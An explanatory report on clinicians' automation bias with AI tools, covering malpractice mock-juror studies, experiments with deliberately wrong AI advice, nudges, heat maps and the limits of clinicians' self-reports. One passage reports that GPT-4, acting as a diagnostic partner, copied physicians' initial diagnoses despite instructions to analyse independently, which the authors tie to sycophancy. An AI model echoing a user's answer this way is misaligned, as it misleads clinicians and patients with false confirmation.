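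There is less evidence about workload. The pathologists seemed to rely on the AI more when they had only ten seconds per image. The registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists time pressure, financial incentives to work fast and fatigue as likely causes of automation bias, but the trial did not vary any of them. Most experiments take place in calmer conditions than a clinical shift, so they may underestimate how much tired or hurried clinicians defer.

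### The legal cost of overruling an AI

A clinician may also follow an AI because overruling it is legally risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research in which members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. The research team, which included the psychologist Michael Bernstein and the statistician Grayson Baird, recruited more than 1,300 people (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

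In the brain case, which involved missed bleeding, 56% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the description did not mention AI. 50% did so when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and 73% did so when the AI had found it. In the chest case, which involved a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer.

Jurors were more lenient when they knew about the AI's errors. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, the share who sided with the plaintiff fell from half to a third once jurors knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Knowing the AI's error rate also made jurors less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people tend to assume AI is always right.

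These results give radiologists a legal reason to defer more to the AI's positive findings than to its negative ones, even when the positive findings are false. If the AI flags a bleed that a radiologist can't see, dismissing the flag puts her at greater legal risk than missing a bleed without AI. She can remove most of that risk by ordering another scan, though the patient bears the anxiety and someone else usually pays for the scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he was concerned about more "defensive medicine" of this kind. The jurors never judged a radiologist who had ordered an unnecessary test. Radiologists have much less legal reason to search an unflagged scan more carefully, since jurors were no harsher when the AI had also missed the disease.

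An earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults found that doctors who follow AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment probably face less legal risk than many physicians believe, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real courts because they read a short description and answered a question, without hearing expert witnesses. Most malpractice claims also end in a private settlement, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The experiments show that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI, but not whether they act on it.

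The American Medical Association has called for laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would mainly help physicians who followed bad advice. If it did not also protect those who overruled good advice, following the AI would carry even less legal risk than overruling it, which could encourage deference.

### Keeping the AI's finding in the record

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) studied how radiologists respond to this kind of pressure in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw a "normal" or "abnormal" result that supposedly came from an AI but was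 chosen by a researcher. The result was wrong in 12 cases, with four cancers marked "normal" and eight healthy patients marked "abnormal".

In one session the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would not. In the last session they again believed it would stay in the file, and a box marked the suspicious region whenever the result was "abnormal". The team excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the deception. The table shows how often the other five made mistakes on the 12 cases.

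| Session | Cancers missed when the AI's result was "normal" | Healthy patients sent for follow-up when the AI's result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The wrong results did a lot of harm in every session, and deleting them from the file reduced it slightly. The reduction was statistically significant for unnecessary follow-up (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13), which fits the idea that radiologists mainly fear having dismissed a finding that later proves correct. However, five radiologists made only 40 readings of the wrongly flagged patients in each session, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two readings.

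A permanent record could have a larger effect in practice, because nobody in the experiment could be sued. The six participants were also among the paper's authors, although they didn't know the experiment's purpose when they read the X-rays.

If a radiologist feels freer to overrule an AI whose result will be deleted, she may also overrule it when it is right. The paper's main results don't measure this, because they compare keeping and deleting only for wrong suggestions. Deletion would also make it harder for a hospital to work out later why someone had missed a cancer.

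### Better judgement or general distrust?

The same uncertainty affects most attempts to reduce automation bias. A safeguard can make clinicians reject more wrong advice by helping them recognise it, or by making them reject more advice of every kind. If the AI is usually right, general distrust will lead them to reject a lot of correct advice.

In a study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians accepted 50% of the wrong AI recommendations and 84% of the correct ones. If a stern warning made them reject a fifth of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted, and the AI were right in 90 of 100 cases, they would accept four of the ten wrong recommendations instead of five. They would also reject about 15 more of the 90 correct ones.

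The same warning looks much better in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong. Out of 100 recommendations, it would prevent five mistakes and cause about eight. A slightly more selective safeguard could show a net benefit in such an experiment and still do harm in a clinic. Judging a safeguard therefore requires measuring its effect on decisions separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

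### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Many researchers recommend that clinicians reach their own decision before they see the AI's. That way, they search the whole image or think through the whole case without being influenced by the AI, and any disagreement with it is easy to see.

Pesapane's breast-imaging experiment gives little sign that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion protects against wrong advice. The six radiologists saw the AI's suggested category before deciding in some cases and after deciding in others. When the researchers had made the suggestion wrong, the radiologists followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) if they saw it before deciding. If they saw it afterward, they changed a correct first reading to match it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). This comparison may make the AI-first order look worse than it is, because some of the 65 readings would have been wrong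 without AI, whereas all 61 revisions replaced a correct answer.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders in diagnosis with a language model. They gave GPT-4 long instructions to act as a diagnostic partner. It produced five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, then a table that compared its reasoning with the physician's, showed where they agreed and listed criticisms of each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven could use the model from the start. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the model, and finally revised or kept their answers.

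Physicians scored an average of 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model gave a second opinion, and 85% when the model's opinion came first. The three-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the model's opinion came first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

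The model averaged 87% on its own, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order protects better against wrong advice. But it suggests that making an independent judgement first may be a disadvantage when the AI is good, because physicians who have already committed to an answer seem to make less use of a better one.

A second opinion still helped far more often than it hurt. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12, and 11 of those 12 fell by a single point out of four. Some of the improvement may come from physicians having a second try at the same case, because Everett and colleagues used the same physicians' first answers as the baseline.

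#### When the model follows the physician

Asking the physician first created another problem because the model tended to adopt her answer, even though the team had instructed it to analyse each case independently and disregard what she had written. In a random sample of 58 cases, the model's own list contained all three of her initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received her answer, but only 3% of the time when it had analysed the case first.

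The model's agreement means little if it has copied the physician's diagnosis, which undermines the main reason for seeking a second opinion. A physician with a wrong diagnosis could paste it into the model, see it near the top of the model's list of diagnoses and feel more certain of it. Everett and colleagues connect this copying to sycophancy, a tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage. A simple remedy would be software that has the model analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer.

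Physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was 92 seconds without the six physicians who didn't follow the procedure.

The tailored system seems to have reduced under-reliance. In the earlier trial, ordinary GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores on the same set of cases. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the larger gain. But no group in their trial used ordinary GPT-4, and only 8% of their physicians had never used a language model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

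#### Two readings in front of a jury

Reading first without AI may also protect the radiologist legally, whether or not it improves the diagnosis. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain although an AI had flagged the scan. 74.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

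Both radiologists made the same mistake, with the same harm to the patient, and the second reading changed only how careful the radiologist appeared. It could still affect deference, because a radiologist who expects a jury to be more understanding has less to fear from dismissing an alarm, whether it is false or true. In *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), an AJMC interview, Bernstein describes the choice of whether to do a second reading as a trade-off between reading time and liability that each practice must settle for itself.

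### Accuracy reminders and coloured signals

A nudge steers people's decisions by making a small change to how a choice is presented, without removing any options. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial by the team that ran the earlier Pakistani trial. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. They randomly assigned half of the physicians to see the recommendations alone and half to see them with a nudge.

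The nudge had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation had a traffic light and a confidence rating, which was the average of ratings from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

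Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points compared with error-free advice, so the nudge may have recovered a good part of a similar loss.

The 7.6-point gain was measured across sound and flawed recommendations together, so different combinations of effects could produce it. The table shows two hypothetical combinations for a model that is wrong in one case in ten.

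| | Change on flawed advice | Change on sound advice | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians recognise errors | +15 points | 0 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| Physicians distrust everything | +25 points | −10 points | +7.5 | −6.5 |

The two parts of the nudge probably affect trust differently. The accuracy line was the same in every case, so it could only raise or lower trust in general. The traffic light varied from case to case, so it could help physicians tell good recommendations from bad ones. The trial can't separate these effects because every physician in the treatment group saw both parts.

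The traffic light reminds physicians to think, but it also gives them useful evidence about the recommendation. A red light means that three models rated the recommendation as doubtful. The physicians may have improved because they had this second opinion, even if their attitude to AI had not changed.

How well this would work outside the trial depends on whether the three models detect real mistakes as easily as planted ones. The researchers wrote errors into the text, and a capable model may readily detect an explanation that doesn't fit the patient. But when a language model makes its own mistake, similar models may well make the same one, so the mistake could receive a high rating. In this trial, GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations from a closely related model. A green light also required complete confidence, so many sound recommendations may have been marked orange or red. Physicians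 who see such warnings every day might come to ignore them.

### Reminding physicians who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether physicians use AI differently depending on who they are told will be held responsible for mistakes. Their analysis covered 96 physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

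A statement at the start made the physician fully responsible in one group and equally responsible with the AI's developers in another. In a "dynamic" group, a reminder of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received neither a statement nor a reminder.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
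| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminder on disagreement | 71.7% | 4 points |

Making physicians fully responsible had no visible effect on accuracy, although the trial was too small to exclude a change of up to nine points either way. This is some evidence against relying on liability alone to keep physicians careful. Sharing responsibility equally may have made them less accurate (p = 0.07). Liu and Wu suggest that people take less care when they share the blame, but didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt.

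The reminder on disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with the control group (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Physicians in the reminder group agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the controls, so the reminder seems to have made them more willing to accept good advice rather than more sceptical.

Physicians who shared responsibility equally also revised their diagnoses more often, by a similar amount, but their final accuracy was 22 points lower than that of physicians who saw the reminder. The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the physicians who saw the reminder were apparently better at choosing when to change their minds. Separate results for right and wrong advice would have tested this directly, but Liu and Wu did not report them.

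The confidence figures warrant some caution. Over ten cases, luck alone would typically move a physician's accuracy about ten points from what she could reasonably expect. An average gap of four points is therefore surprisingly small, unless the physicians knew very well which of their answers were right.

A reminder that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree also can't help when both make the same mistake. In this trial, physicians who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the reminder might become less effective with repetition. The experiment was also online, so no physician risked a real complaint or lawsuit.

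### Heat maps and boxes

Heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions in the respiratory-failure study, but Pesapane's experiment had a more encouraging result.

Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with an AI's suggested BI-RADS category, and finally with the category and a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI. The researchers had changed 30% of the suggestions by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. With heat maps, the radiologists followed 17.8% of the wrong suggestions that came before their own decision, compared with 36.1% without them. When the suggestion came after their decision, they abandoned a correct reading in 17.2% of cases with heat maps and 33.9% without.

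Both rates roughly halved, but the effect was smaller in the statistical models. The adjusted odds of following a wrong suggestion fell by 44%, whereas the odds calculated from the raw counts fell by 62%. Also, the radiologists saw the heat maps only in the last session, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time. By then, some may have remembered difficult cases or learned that the AI's categories could be wrong.

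The way the researchers created the errors may also have helped. They changed the suggested category, but the heat map presumably still showed the AI's original analysis. A radiologist who saw a suggestion of "suspicious" next to a nearly blank map might conclude that something was wrong. When a real AI misreads a mammogram, its category and heat map come from the same misreading and will often agree. In the respiratory-failure study, the heat maps came from the biased models, which may be why clinicians found the maps less useful.

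On the mammograms with unaltered suggestions, the radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and heat maps, so they had not avoided incorrect advice by ignoring the AI altogether. AuntMinnieEurope does not give their accuracy on the same cases with AI but no heat maps, so it is unclear whether the heat maps made them reject some correct advice.

A box around the suspicious region is a simpler explanation that shows only where the AI found something. In the chest X-ray study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists with boxes missed 20.7% of the cancers that the AI had wrongly called normal, compared with 33.0% without boxes. They also detected more of the cancers that the AI had correctly called abnormal. A good safeguard should improve performance both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, as the boxes did here.

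However, the misses were on X-rays with no box, because the AI's result for them was "normal". Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on flagged images, leaving radiologists more energy to search the others. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, because the session with boxes always came last and the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. Visual search experiments also give reason to expect the opposite effect, since reliable marks made people search less.

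### Showing when the AI is uncertain

An AI's score normally indicates how suspicious an image is, but not how reliable the score is. At the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in December 2026, researchers presented a mammography system that tries to add this information. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that the system sorts each case into one of three zones. The AI's positive prediction is reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative prediction is reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

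Readers found 61.7% of cancers without AI, 73.3% with a standard AI and 95% with the three zones (93% in the article's summary). Of the mammograms they judged negative, 66.4%, 71.1% and 94.6%, respectively, really had no cancer. Specificity did not differ significantly. By rough calculation from the other figures, it was no lower with the zones than with standard AI, so readers apparently did not find more cancers just by calling more women back.

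The system is meant to prevent automation bias, but most of this improvement probably came from more deference. If readers found 62% of the cancers in the uncertain zone, as they did overall without AI, and every cancer outside it, they could have reached 95% only if no more than about one cancer in eight was in that zone. They must therefore have found most of the additional cancers where the system marked the AI as reliable. With standard AI, they had evidently ignored a lot of correct advice.

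This makes mistakes in the reliable zones more dangerous. When the system places a cancer in the rule-out zone, the radiologist sees a negative prediction labelled as reliable and may then hesitate to report a faint shadow. Pesapane warned in connection with his own study that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive", and a high-reliability label is a clear signal of confidence. The published averages don't show how readers responded to such cases.

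Cancer was also far more common in the test set than in ordinary screening. A third of the mammograms that readers cleared without AI turned out to show cancer, whereas nearly all mammograms cleared in screening are healthy. A system tuned on such a set might place cases in different zones when cancer is rare. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that the results could support more selective reliance on AI but that larger studies in varied screening populations are needed.

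## Can clinicians tell when AI has changed their judgement?

Clinicians can usually say what they decided, and often what they were thinking about at the time. They are less reliable about why they made the decision and where they looked, and they can't observe what they would have decided without the AI. Most of the evidence for this comes from psychology experiments outside medicine. Few researchers have compared what clinicians say about their own trust, attention or reasoning with a record of what they did.

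### Several claims in one remark

A radiologist who says her AI tool "only confirms what I saw" is claiming that she found the suspicious spot before she looked at the AI's output and that she would have made the same decision without it. If she says "It makes me pause", she is claiming that she takes longer, and probably implying that she uses the time to check the AI against other evidence. But clinicians can take longer without checking other evidence more. In the intensive care simulation, physicians looked longer at unsafe advice but not significantly longer at the patient's chart.

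A clinician who says "I agreed because the shadow looked suspicious" is explaining why she agreed. If she says "I think differently now", she is comparing her present thinking with her thinking months ago and attributing the difference to the AI.

Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that automation bias and complacency both involve "letting the AI change the radiologist's level of suspicion without realizing it". This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, but if she is right, asking radiologists whether the AI influenced them will miss the cases researchers most want to find.

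### Inferring the causes of a judgement

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people think of a plausible cause and report that instead of recalling the process, although it feels to them like introspection.

In one demonstration, they asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The passersby chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

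Another experiment more closely resembles working with an AI's score. Sixty students guessed how people had behaved on average in three psychology studies, and some first learned how one person had behaved. This information shifted their guesses strongly in some cases and not at all in others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. A doctor who says that an AI's estimate influenced her "somewhat" may likewise be giving an answer that sounds reasonable, regardless of how much the estimate affected her judgement.

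People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high school students gave their opinions on busing schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed it in small groups with a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the group's view. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions, warning that the answers would be checked. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along.

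A radiologist who looks at an AI's output seconds after forming her own view has much less time to forget that view. But if she never wrote it down, or had only a vague suspicion, she could still remember her view as closer to the AI's answer than it was.

#### Self-knowledge or a good guess?

Under Nisbett and Wilson's strict test of self-knowledge, a person's explanation of her own judgement counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has just a general description of the situation.

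Nisbett and Bellows applied this test to women who read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The women judged the applicant and said how each detail had affected their judgements. For her intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the details' true effects, but the guesses of outsiders who had never seen the file correlated 0.98. For how much they liked her, the women's reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly.

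Each correlation was based on only five details, so the low ones are very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the −0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.9 to 0.8. The close agreement between the women and the outsiders (0.77 to 0.99 across four judgements) is better evidence that both groups used the same common-sense theories.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people are often right about the causes of their judgements, mainly when the real cause is conspicuous and seems likely to matter. A bright box on an X-ray meets both conditions. But they expected people to be especially bad at noticing anchoring, and to rarely mention the influence of something that did not happen. If so, a radiologist may well know that a prompt made her look again, but not that the absence of a prompt reassured her. Interviews would then reveal commission errors more readily than omission errors.

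Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

### When verbal reports can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when they ask. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items. Soon afterwards they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and retrieval is slower and less complete. If they never attended to the information, they have nothing to retrieve and will infer an answer if a researcher presses them for one.

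They objected that many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's evidence invited people to theorise. In one experiment, the researcher told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had. Participants could not answer from memory, because they had not compared themselves with anyone while taking the shocks.

The same objection applies to asking a doctor how much an AI influenced her. To answer, she would have to compare her decision with the one she would have made without the AI, but she never made that second decision.

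People's reports of their own thinking can be very accurate when researchers ask about something they were attending to. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants stated a rule before placing each card, and their placement matched the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, a sorting rule is much easier to put into words than the look of a tumour.

Nisbett and Wilson disagreed with Ericsson and Simon about a classic experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically soon found the solution, which was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Nisbett and Wilson took this as a failure of introspection. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that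 everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint. Those who didn't mention it said the idea had come to them all at once, and in Ericsson and Simon's model a very quick step may leave nothing to report.

A hint can change what people think of without their knowing it. This matters particularly for experts, because with practice they do more of a task by recognising familiar patterns. Recognition may take only a tenth of a second and leaves just the result in short-term memory. A resident who examines a chest X-ray region by region may be able to describe her reasoning more fully than a senior colleague who sees the tumour at once.

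A clinician's failure to mention the AI when describing a decision is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't affect her. If she does mention its score, she probably paid attention to it.

### Ratings of explanations and actual prescriptions

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' opinions of AI explanations with the doses they prescribed. Eighty-six intensive care doctors, with a median of 11 years' experience, each saw 16 patient cases on a computer and prescribed doses of fluid and a vasopressor. Depending on the case, the screen showed no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation of which patient data had most influenced them.

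The AI changed what doctors prescribed. When doctors saw its suggestion, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those prescribed for the same patients without advice. When they also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85 millilitres an hour, so adding the explanation had no clear effect.

Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. The ratings did not correlate with how close their doses had been to the AI's, and the team concluded that self-reports may not be a valid way to evaluate AI explanations.

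The doctors may have judged their own behaviour correctly despite the missing correlation. If the explanations had little effect on anyone, the ratings had little influence to reflect, and the doctors were arguably right as a group to rate them low, at about 2 out of 5 on average. A doctor may also have rated an explanation as useful because it gave her a reason to reject the AI's dose, in which case a high rating would go with a dose far from the AI's. Some participants commented that the data the AI had relied on made little physiological sense.

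The team also measured how close each doctor's dose was to the AI's, not how far the doctor had shifted towards it, so a doctor who would have prescribed the same dose without the AI counted as following it perfectly.

The ratings were also a blunt instrument. Most were low, which left little variation to correlate with anything, and each doctor gave one overall rating for explanations that accompanied several different cases. Psychologists estimate how much such imprecision weakens a correlation with this formula:

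observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. Suppose the true correlation between usefulness and influence is 0.5, and both measures have a reliability of 0.5. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of only 0.25, which they could easily miss with 86 doctors.

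Doctors can sincerely prefer not to use an AI system and still adjust their doses toward its suggestions. Asked how likely they were to use one for such prescriptions, trainees averaged 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors 2.16, yet the AI's suggestions had shifted the group's doses. Enthusiasm for AI before the experiment explained less than 1% of the variation in how closely doctors followed it.

### Ratings of explanations and gaze

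In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues made a similar comparison with the 19 doctors from the intensive care simulation who had usable eye-tracking data. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 overall on a scale from 0 to 4. For each of the four kinds of explanation, the team found no correlation between how useful doctors thought it was and how many times they fixated on it.

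One kind of explanation showed the doctors examples from the AI's training data that had influenced its advice. They gave it the lowest rating, 1.4, but it drew the most gaze relative to its size on the screen, about six times as much as expected by chance. It contained a lot of text, so they may have needed longer to read it.

A long look can therefore mean that an explanation is helpful or that it is hard to follow. The comparison shows that researchers can't use usefulness ratings in place of eye tracking. It doesn't show that the doctors were wrong about their own attention, because the rating didn't measure where they thought they had looked. The sample is also very small: with 19 doctors, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.45 in either direction.

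### Lower trust in advice that people accept

Choudhury and colleagues also measured trust in their pilot study of nurses and physicians. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and then, before learning whether it was correct, rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. Their trust score was the average of the three ratings.

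Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by 0.77 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. In one of the two sets of cases, the fifth recommendation was the first wrong one. Average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth recommendation to 3.56 on the fifth, but 16 of 34 participants still accepted the wrong recommendation.

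The averages could arise even if nobody sensed an error and accepted the advice anyway. Suppose participants recognised half of the errors, rejected that advice and trusted it 1.5 points less than correct advice, but missed the other half and trusted and accepted that advice as usual. Their average trust in wrong advice would be 0.75 points lower, and they would accept half of it, without accepting any advice they had trusted less.

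Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that individuals recognised errors before accepting them. Comparing trust scores for accepted wrong recommendations with those for accepted correct ones would give a better idea of whether they did. Lower trust in the wrong ones would suggest that people had some doubt about them but accepted them anyway.

The ratings have other problems as a measure of private doubt. Participants gave them after making the decision, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit it, and the question about acting on the advice nearly repeats the decision. Trust was also about half a point lower on cases that participants found difficult, so a low score may reflect uncertainty about the patient as much as suspicion of the AI. This is a particular concern because most participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all such diagnoses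 on their own.

### Remembering where one has looked

An eye tracker can check whether someone searched a whole image, and people seem to be poor judges of this themselves. Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016), in *You think you know where you looked?*, tested how well people could recall their own eye movements after searching a scene or looking for a change in it. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, report that the participants who had examined a scene for three seconds marked their own fixations no better than they guessed where another person had looked. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, they showed no special knowledge of their own gaze.

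People do somewhat better when they only have to recognise their fixations. In the three experiments in *Where have eye been?* (Foulsham and Kingstone, 2013), participants could tell their own fixations from random locations, or from fixations on a different picture, better than chance. They did much worse, though still better than chance, when the alternative was someone else's fixations on the same picture. So people retain some trace of where they looked, but part of what seems like memory is probably inference, since someone who remembers a face in the picture can assume that she looked at it.

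Nisbett and Wilson listed what people are paying attention to among the private facts they know about themselves. People may know this at the time, but these experiments suggest that they forget much of the detail within seconds.

A radiologist who always searches images in the same order might give a better account than these participants. But she could be describing her routine rather than what she did on a particular image. If an AI mark had led her to skip part of the routine, she might not know.

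Poor memory for gaze doesn't necessarily cause misses. Drew and Williams had 109 people search for a faint target, with and without feedback on where they had already looked. The feedback improved accuracy in only one of six experiments, and the benefit disappeared when the team repeated that experiment with more frequent targets. In the original experiment, the feedback appeared after a first answer and highlighted the areas the person had viewed least. These areas included the target in only about 8% of the images that contained one, so the feedback had little to correct.

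### How thinking aloud can alter the task

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by having clinicians say what they are thinking as they work. Nagendran and colleagues suggest using this method to study how AI affects prescribing decisions, but they warn in their eye-tracking paper that talking can change how people approach a task and adds to their mental load.

According to Ericsson and Simon, the effect of thinking aloud depends on the kind of thought being voiced. Voicing a thought that is already in words should change little, but describing a mental image takes longer because the speaker has to find the words. In an experiment by Karpf, 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many visual puzzles as 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% more time.

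Having to give reasons can change how people think. Gagné and Smith asked participants to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version.

A doctor who has to explain why she agrees with an AI may examine its advice more carefully than she normally would, which would lead researchers to underestimate her usual automation bias. Even a neutral instruction to think aloud could distort the results of a study on whether disagreement with an AI slows radiologists down, because describing a scan also takes time. People also tend to stop talking when a task is most demanding, which may be when the AI has contradicted them.

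If a researcher asks a doctor whether she checked the AI's dose against the chart, she learns what the researcher considers important and may start checking more often. A doctor who mentions unprompted that the patient's blood pressure didn't fit the recommended dose gives better evidence that she checked. To find out whether talking while working changes doctors' decisions or how long they take, researchers can compare them with a second group that works in silence.

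### What clinicians' accounts are good for

Self-reports are often the best source on motives. A radiologist may order an extra scan because she fears a lawsuit, which her gaze or reading time would not reveal. But she may misjudge how much the fear matters, or give a more respectable reason. An experiment can test the fear's effect by varying the legal risk, as researchers did when they told radiologists either that an AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would not.

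Clinicians' accounts also describe workarounds that an experiment cannot record. In the interviews on stroke AI, radiologists said they often decided before looking at the output because the tool was too slow. Choudhury and colleagues describe earlier research in which intensive care clinicians "negotiated" with an AI's treatment advice by accepting some parts, rejecting others or delaying action. A study that only let clinicians accept or reject the advice would not have recorded this.

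Doctors' complaints about an AI can give researchers hypotheses to test. For example, some of the 86 intensive care doctors found the AI's explanations physiologically implausible, which may be why the explanations had so little effect. A researcher could test this by giving some doctors a plausible explanation for a recommended dose and others an implausible one.

The most useful accounts concern a particular case and come soon after it. Ericsson and Simon mention a study in which researchers asked pilots returning from combat to recall a specific occasion when they had been disoriented and describe what they had seen, heard or felt. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was there and fill the gaps with theory.

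Clinicians' claims that their judgement has changed over months are therefore especially weak. The radiologist Paul Yi was describing what the work demands when he told Knowable Magazine that catching the rare errors of a usually accurate AI "requires a whole mental rewiring". A radiologist who says her own thinking has been rewired is comparing it with her memory of how she used to think, and the busing experiment shows how far such memories can shift. She will also have read thousands more scans in the meantime, so even if her thinking has changed, AI may not be the cause.

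### Which measurement fits which claim?

Routine records can test some claims without an experiment. Kottler suggests monitoring how often radiologists agree with an AI and talking to those who agree too much or too little. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a radiologist agrees with it in 99, she must have accepted at least four of its five errors, however vigilant she believes she is. But agreeing in 95 cases would not prove good judgement, since she could have accepted all five errors and rejected five correct results.

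Other claims need a comparison that clinicians can't make from memory. The table gives a suitable measurement for each.

| What a clinician might say | What she is claiming | Measurement it would need |
|---|---|---|
| "It only confirms what I saw." | She would have decided the same without the AI. | A recorded judgement before the output appears, or readings of the same cases with and without AI |
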